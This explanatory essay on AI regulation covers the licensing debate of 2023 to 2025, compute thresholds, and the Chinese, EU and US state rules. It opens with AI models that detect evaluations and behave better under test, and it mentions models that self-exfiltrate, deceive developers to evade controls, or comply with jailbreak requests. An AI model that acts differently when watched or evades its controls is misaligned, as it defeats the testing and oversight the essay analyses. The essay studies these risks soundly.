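A drug trial is informative because the drug affects patients' bodies in the same way during the trial as it affects later patients' bodies. Some AI models, by contrast, can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the best model rated the test as more test-like 83% of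 the time. People did better, at 92%, but newer models have probably narrowed the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of independent experts, warned that this ability had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and in 2015 an employee explained the software to American regulators against his managers' instructions. AI regulators could likewise require a limited release, with close monitoring, before a general one. But a road test of a dirty car adds only a little pollution, whereas a dangerous model could do serious damage during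 a limited release. Whistleblowers may also be less help, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software themselves, but an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests.

Some tests are harder for a model to fool. If engineers train a model specifically to do a dangerous task and it still fails, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability. Such tests could support approval of weaker models, but they cannot show that a model capable of the task won't do it. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, and try to suppress them, but this method is still experimental.

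Rare failures are a separate problem because finding them takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million test conversations without a failure. Computers can run that many, which is an advantage over drug trials. However, a model that passed could still misbehave up to 100 times a day if it had 100 million daily conversations, and the estimate is unreliable if the test conversations don't resemble real ones.

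Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose a regulator is 80% sure that a model is safe and will approve it above 90%. Safe models pass the test 99% of the time and dangerous ones 5% of the time. If the model passes, the regulator can be almost 99% sure that it is safe, and should approve it. But if dangerous models often recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the regulator's confidence only to 83%, which is not enough for approval. A failure would still lower that confidence from 80% to 17%, so the test could justify refusing a model but not approving one.

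## The argument over licensing AI developers, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to require licences for companies like his. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, less than six months earlier. By September, Microsoft, a group of researchers and two senators had also proposed licensing the most powerful AI models. Congress enacted none of these proposals, and within two years Altman had stopped calling for licensing.

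### The proposals of 2023

Altman proposed an agency that would license developers whose models exceeded some level of capability, and could revoke their licences, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The agency would set safety standards, and outside experts would check whether models met them. One example he gave, SecurityWeek reported, was a rule to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. He did not say how capable a model would have to be to need a licence. Altman (2023) was less definite in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he asked the government to consider either licensing or registration, which is much milder.

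Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published its own plan, *Governing AI*, nine days later. Under the plan, the makers of ordinary AI applications would only have to follow existing laws, such as those against discrimination in lending. The developer of a powerful model would have to meet safety and security requirements before release, and would then need a licence to offer the model for permitted uses. The model would have to run in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have to maintain strong security and comply with export controls. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, would also have to run in licensed data centres, so that the operator could step in if the system's own controls failed.

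Microsoft would probably have got these licences easily. It had built the Iowa data centre, with more than 10,000 advanced chips, where OpenAI developed GPT-4. The plan did allow a power company to license its own data centre instead of renting one.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline of a law. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The body could audit the companies, and people harmed by a model could sue. The outline was broader than Altman's proposal because it would also cover small companies that make facial recognition systems.

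The most careful licensing proposal came from 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. To get a deployment licence, a developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it and show that it met safety standards. The results would determine the terms of release. A developer could freely release a model that showed no sign of severe risk. A model that could help design both vaccines and dangerous viruses might need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk, it would have to keep the model secure and unreleased, and should consider deleting it.

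A development licence would apply before there was a model to test. The developer would have to show that it could protect the model from theft, assess the risks before each large training run and keep a register of safety incidents. The researchers did not call for either licence to be introduced immediately. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

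*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) showed how a government could divide the licences between companies. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

### Harm before and after release

Supporters of licensing argue that a frontier model might do severe, irreversible harm, and might do it before its developer releases it, so punishing the developer afterwards would come too late. They add that licensing is practical because few companies can train such a model and the computers they need are hard to hide.

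Anderljung and colleagues were concerned about severe harms, such as a model helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. They accepted that the models then in use did not seem to have these abilities. But new abilities can appear without warning during training, so they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might have them.

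Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, objected in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that a hypothetical apocalypse was distracting Congress from existing harms such as fraud and faked videos. Those harms are a good reason to enforce the laws against fraud, but they don't count against a licence meant for a different danger. A stronger objection is that almost any new technology could conceivably cause a disaster, so the case for a licence depends on evidence about particular models. The tests that would supply that evidence are still weak.

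Like product approval, a licence that applied only at release would come too late to prevent theft or private use of the model. A company might never release its model and instead use it to trade on financial markets. A development licence would cover these cases, but it would also give officials power over research, where the free-speech problem is most serious.

Officials could limit that power by making the development licence cover only security. They would check the developer's locks, computer defences and staff vetting, and would not have to predict what the model could do. Security standards are easier to write than standards for a model's safety, because security specialists already protect valuable files in other industries.

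The harm is irreversible mainly because people can copy a model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, people had broken Meta's terms by posting the weights on several websites. A licensing rule that made developers prove their security first might have prevented such a leak, but licensing does not stop a developer abroad from publishing its weights on purpose.

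### Evasion and the lead of closed models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against the 2023 proposals in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, and that more people can do so as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, took 384 chips and 60 days, or about 550,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $800,000 at the cheapest rental price they found, $1.44 per chip-hour. They concluded that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most, and that enforcing it would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented cooperation between countries.

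Evidence on open models, whose weights anyone can download, suggests that even a few years was an overestimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. By then, many of the strongest open models came from China. If an American regulator had refused to license a dangerous closed model, people might have been able to download an open model with similar abilities within a year.

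These estimates probably understate what licensing could achieve, for two reasons. Benchmark scores can overstate how well a model does in practical work. Open developers also learn from closed models, so slowing closed developers might slow open ones too. In March 2023, for example, Stanford researchers spent less than 600 dollars retraining LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, though later research found that such imitations fell short of the original.

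Licensing is a poor way to contain a capability permanently, but it could give defenders time to prepare for some threats, if they use it. A software company could repair many of the security flaws that a new model finds before criminals get an equally good one, and three months might be enough to fix the most urgent. Hospitals would need longer than that to prepare for an engineered virus.

Brookings compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. While Wheeler was at the FCC, its staff traced an illegal station to a laptop and transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. They could find it because a radio station has to broadcast. Running a downloaded model at home gives off no such signal, but training a frontier model uses enough chips and electricity to be noticeable.

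### What a compute threshold can catch

A rough calculation suggests that an inspector could find a training run that reaches the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about 140 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips and some 40 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 30,000 American homes. Falcon's training used about one four-hundredth of the threshold amount of computation.

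The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If a dangerous ability first appears at 10^26 operations, the computation needed to reproduce it after t months is

10^26 / 2^(t/8)

After two years, training an equally capable model would take an eighth of the computation set as the threshold, and after four years a sixty-fourth. At the same chip prices, the 140-million-dollar training run would then cost about 2 million dollars, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Lowering the threshold at the same rate would keep it covered, but would also bring in every company and many universities with 2 million dollars to spend. As chips got cheaper, more and more unremarkable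 models would exceed a fixed threshold.

Training computation has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It tends to do better when it uses more computation on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

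Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether the first model's work counts. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so some work happens twice. A model that went on learning after release would keep adding to its total. Developers could use unclear rules to stay just under the threshold, and different states might count differently.

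Regulators could instead apply the rules to any model that shows a dangerous ability, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for such abilities. A compute threshold doesn't create that incentive, and it applies before training starts. It can still work as a first filter for deciding which developers to examine, provided that regulators revise it often and don't assume that every model below it is safe.

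### Incumbents and inexpert regulators

Wheeler's main objection was that licences enrich the companies that already hold them. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In his experience, these licences reduced competition and created near-monopolies, whose owners used their political influence to weaken the conditions meant to serve the public. He wanted Congress to create the agency Altman proposed, but to give it standards to enforce on everyone who offers AI instead of having it license a few large companies.

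The comparison with radio is only partly fair. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude competitors. An AI authority could license every developer that met its conditions, as governments do with drivers. A company that can spend 140 million dollars on one training run can also afford substantial paperwork. But AI companies could still capture the authority, much as Wheeler's broadcasters got inconvenient conditions removed. Anderljung and colleagues suggest involving a wide range of groups in writing the rules, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before they can work for a company they regulated.

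Narayanan and Kapoor thought that concentrating AI in a few companies would itself be dangerous. If thousands of applications use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it undervalues may not get an interview anywhere. The owners of a few popular chatbots could also influence what millions of people think. These dangers are real, but they are a reason to oppose licensing only if it would concentrate the market much more than the expense of training already does.

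A regulator also needs people who understand the technology. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and doubted that American agencies had the technical and institutional capacity to make them work. Smith, who favours licensing, agrees that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning. He suggests giving the job of licensing to the Commerce Department, which already controls exports of advanced chips, or to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience of keeping nuclear secrets.

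One way around the shortage is to make developers do more of the work. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the law start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely. Developers would work out how to comply, under close supervision by officials and outside experts, and the government would write more detailed rules as it learned. This assumes that officials can judge a company's safety plan more easily than they can write one. That is plausible for security, because a regulator can hire people to try to break in, but less plausible for a model's behaviour, because officials may have to rely almost entirely on the developer's own tests, as the FAA did with Boeing's MCAS software.

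### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose regulating companies, which would avoid most of the arguments over thresholds. In their example, the rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems. Spending is easier for legislators to understand than training computation, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

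A company-wide rule could also cover risks that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one can carry out complicated projects by itself but has no information about biological weapons, and a weaker one has that information. An examiner who tested them separately might pass both.

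The rule would also make it less important to decide when a retrained model counts as a new one, the problem that makes drug approval an awkward precedent for AI. Developers would report regularly on all their models' abilities, and again before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. Banks already work under similar rules, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

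A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators routinely treat businesses under common control as one. A more serious problem is that smaller developers may eventually be able to build dangerous models for much less than 1 billion dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest spending heavily on defences, since strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

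They take no position on how strict the rules should be, and their approach could support anything from a duty to disclose to a full licence. A licence for the whole company might be hard to enforce, because an authority would be very reluctant to close a developer if hundreds of millions of people and many businesses relied on its models. The authority would need smaller penalties, such as stopping one training run or delaying one release, much as the FAA limited Boeing's production without closing its factory.

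### Why no licence became law

Licensing failed despite public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a US poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent favoured approval by a regulator for certain AI systems, and another from April 2023 that put support at 70 percent. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties backed a new federal agency at Altman's hearing. But Blumenthal and Hawley's outline never became a detailed licensing bill.

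In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, the security of the resulting models and the results of safety tests. The order did not require developers to get permission, and no existing model was large enough to be covered. President Trump could revoke the order without Congress, and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

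California's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing to train. Legislators added the cost test because critics warned that, as computing became cheaper, the bill would otherwise cover ordinary models. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than 500 million dollars of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. The bill relied on disclosure and liability instead of a licence, so developers would not have needed anyone's approval to train or release a model.

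In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have regulated AI developers without licensing them. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. OpenAI had opposed the bill, saying that Congress should regulate frontier models.

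Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, asked what a heavy-handed system of prior approval would do to America's chances in the AI race, and Altman replied that it would be disastrous. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also supported licensing in 2023, but Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes both him and Altman as urging a hands-off approach.

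By 2025, Chinese developers had nearly caught up, the new administration disliked regulation, and OpenAI had far more revenue to lose from a delayed release. The change of position is some evidence against the theory that the companies wanted licences to keep out competitors, because they had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023. Their earlier request may still have been insincere, since they risked very little by asking for a law that Congress was unlikely to pass.

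### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model, or publish its weights, without meeting these duties. The fine would be at least 1 million dollars a day. That minimum would do little to deter a company with revenue of 10 billion dollars a year, or about 27 million a day, but the bill sets no maximum.

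The department would run classified tests in which teams tried to get past each model's safeguards as skilled attackers would. They would look for signs that a model could help make weapons, copy itself or deceive the people in charge of it. The developer would receive a report on the risks. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for dealing with AI far more capable than people, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

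S. 2938 would not create a licence in the full sense. A licensing authority can refuse an applicant, but under this bill a developer could take the tests, fail all of them and still release the model lawfully. The department could recommend safeguards but not require them. The bill resembles a licence in making release illegal until the developer has met certain conditions, but these require only that the developer cooperate, not that the model be safe. Using a model inside the company would also remain legal, although the duty to cooperate would apply from the start of training.

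In practice the department might have more power than this suggests. The bill does not define taking part or set a deadline for finishing the tests. If taking part meant waiting for the results, officials could hold up a release for months without formal power to refuse it, and the developer would have no decision to challenge in court.

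## AI rules in force in China, the European Union and American states

China requires many AI companies to satisfy officials before offering a service to the public. The European Union lets developers release a model without approval, but can later order them to withdraw it. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Only the Chinese system works much like a licence, and it mostly screens for forbidden content rather than the dangers that led Americans to propose licensing.

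### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. In Digital Policy Alert's translation, Article 1 says the Measures aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI and protect national security and the public interest. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a developer can train a model of any size and use it privately without telling the CAC.

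A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this includes almost any public chatbot. The company first tests its model against an official standard. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of banned keywords and details of its training data. The provincial office runs its own tests and passes the file to the national CAC, which can test the model again. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the service must display.

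Chinese law distinguishes a filing from a licence. A filing is supposed only to inform an authority, much like registration, and the Measures don't say that the CAC can refuse one, but in practice it can. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that CAC officials had audited a Hangzhou company at its office. An employee said that the company's model failed the first time, for reasons that were not very clear, and that the company asked competitors what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

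Companies might be better off with a formal licence requirement than with a filing requirement. China's Administrative Licensing Law normally gives officials 20 working days to decide on an application. If they refuse, they must give reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. The 2023 Measures contain no such guarantees for companies that file. The US Supreme Court objected to much the same defects in Maryland's film censorship.

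China also has a process closer to true registration. If a model has already passed the full assessment, a company that builds a service on it through the developer's interface can usually register with the provincial office instead of going through the assessment itself.

The first chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025, and officials reported a total of more than 700 by the end of 2025. The CAC lists the services it has accepted but not those it has rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The growth in the total shows, however, that the system has not limited the market to a few large companies.

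### What the Chinese tests measure

The test standard, TC260-003, dates from February 2024, and a national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of what the government calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. Asia Growth Partners' *Generative AI Services Interim Measures* describes the same requirement in the 2023 rules. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

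A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all.

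A 5% failure rate may be tolerable if the worst result is an embarrassing remark about a politician, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a virus, since someone who asked in twenty different ways could expect to get them about once. The standard directs companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it includes no test for any of these.

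A model can pass a political screen and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published an *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which covered several models from one of China's leading developers. Under a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models the testers chose for comparison. The centre has an interest in promoting American AI, and DeepSeek's own service may have filters that the bare model lacks, but neither easily explains so large a gap.

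China's rules, like the English press licence, screen for forbidden opinions, but the CAC examines the system that generates the text because it could not read every answer in advance. China's experience shows that a government can test hundreds of AI services before release. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government could test them for catastrophic risks, because recognising a forbidden opinion is easier than discovering what a model can do.

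### The European Union's model rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how they built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their weights openly are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

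The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so reaching it would cost about a tenth as much, or roughly 14 million dollars. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

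The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

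The Commission's guidelines also cover retrained models. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models, but it could fail to cover a change that removes a model's safeguards using little computation.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and examine a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the developer to reduce any serious systemic risk it finds, and it can restrict sales of the model in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

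The European rules resemble a licence mainly in that the Commission can withdraw a model. This power, like a licence, is of little use once the model's weights are public. A developer can also avoid the Commission by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would give up about 450 million potential customers.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a model developer or ordered a model off the market under the AI Act. Its best-known action over a chatbot was under the Digital Services Act, which was already enforceable and regulates online platforms, including the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under that law after people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real people.

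### Safety plans in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that trains such a model but has less revenue therefore has fewer duties, even if its model is just as dangerous.

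California requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that these are foreseeable risks that a model will help to kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. They include expert-level help with weapons, major cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any outside evaluations. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

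New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature. She complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act, which she signed in March 2026, drops that ban and mostly copies California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

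The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to publish their plans and follow them. A plan must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, which product approval does not cover. The developer must send officials a summary of its assessments of those internal risks every three months, unless it agrees on another schedule with the state.

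The weakness of these laws is that each developer writes the standard it must meet. A company can change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that publishes strict limits takes more legal risk than one that publishes lax ones, which could discourage it from promising much. But the laws do give prosecutors, journalists and employees something definite to compare the company's conduct with. Major developers had already published such plans voluntarily, as the New York legislature noted, but could ignore them without breaking the law.

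### New York's registration duty

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with its name, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also name anyone who owns at least 5% of it. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the details change. The developers share the cost of the new office in the Department of Financial Services that runs the scheme.

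This is registration rather than licensing. Developing a model without a statement is illegal, but the Act gives the office no grounds for turning away a developer that supplies accurate information and pays its share. The penalty for failing to file is 1,000 dollars a day plus the unpaid share, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Operating unregistered for a year would cost a company 365,000 dollars in daily penalties, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue that makes it a large developer. The company would probably worry more about the publicity, because the office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

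The scheme could still be useful if New York later wants stricter rules. Officials would already know which companies to regulate and whom to call in an emergency, and the industry would be paying their salaries. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department also has broad power to make rules under the Act.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so they can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal decision. Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).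 If people are in imminent danger, the limit in California and New York falls to 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act defines an incident narrowly. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt, unless the event falls into another category. If a foreign government copied a frontier model but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft under the act. California's definition has the same gap. This is a serious omission, because officials could do most to limit the damage between a theft and the first injury. Both laws do require developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

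Incident reports are confidential. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Aviation regulators publish detailed accounts of what went wrong that other airlines can learn from. An anonymised summary is much less useful in an industry with so few companies, and it might have to leave out almost everything to stop readers from identifying the company involved.

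Whistleblowers matter more for AI than for most products because outsiders can't see how a company trains a model or uses it internally. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Punished employees can sue. Because this protection covers only those employees, it may not help a salesperson or contractor who discovers a problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

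Illinois protects people who disclose violations of its AI law in good faith and requires internal reporting procedures for covered employees. RAISE has no whistleblower section of its own. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

### Illinois and annual audits

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. The law firm Akerman points out that this left California and New York without a clear way to verify that developers follow their own plans.

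The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. The law uses much the same definitions and plans as California's, and also requires large developers to file disclosure statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits it requires begin a year later. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

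Each year, an independent auditor will examine whether a large developer has complied with its duties, including its own safety plan. If a company promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, then skipped the test to meet a deadline, it would have to hide this from an auditor with access to its records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification a significant new requirement.

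But the auditor checks only whether the company follows its plan, so a company that follows a weak plan could pass while one that sometimes breaks an ambitious plan could fail. An annual audit may also come months after a release, when the company may have already replaced the model. Annual audits are better suited to finding lasting problems, such as an understaffed safety team, than to preventing a single bad launch.

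The auditors will need to understand machine learning as well as weapons or cyberattacks, and few people do. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay gives the auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

### How California will recognise verifiers

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about who should do this checking. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor.

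Under the signed text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how to recognise verifiers. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the tests, measurements and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. To draw up the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers will presumably prefer cheap, undemanding verifiers.

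The company being assessed can pay the verifier at "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, taking account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, incompetence and lapses in cybersecurity. Every year the verifier must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The law does not require the verifier to name the developers it examined or report what it found.

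A ban on success fees removes only the most obvious incentive for a verifier to favor its clients. Suppose a verifier has ten clients, each paying 2 million dollars a year. If it writes a damning report on one, it still gets that year's fee, but the client may hire someone else the next year. The verifier would then lose a tenth of its income, and more if the report scared off other clients. Boeing's influence over the employees who checked the 737 MAX caused a similar problem in aviation.

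There is good experimental evidence on how to reduce this bias. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. SB 813 uses none of these methods, although the agency may be able to add some through its criteria. Repeating an auditor's work would be harder in AI, because no instrument measures a model's safety the way instruments measure pollution.

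As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries caused by a model that a recognised body had certified. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. In the law as signed, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This gives developers much less reason to volunteer for an audit. It also avoids the risk of lenient verifiers selling protection from lawsuits.

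AB 1405 is stricter about who can sell an audit. From January 2029, anyone who offers or carries out an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors cannot check their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit, and anyone who recently worked at the company on the matter being audited must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so an auditor could write a favorable report and then apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

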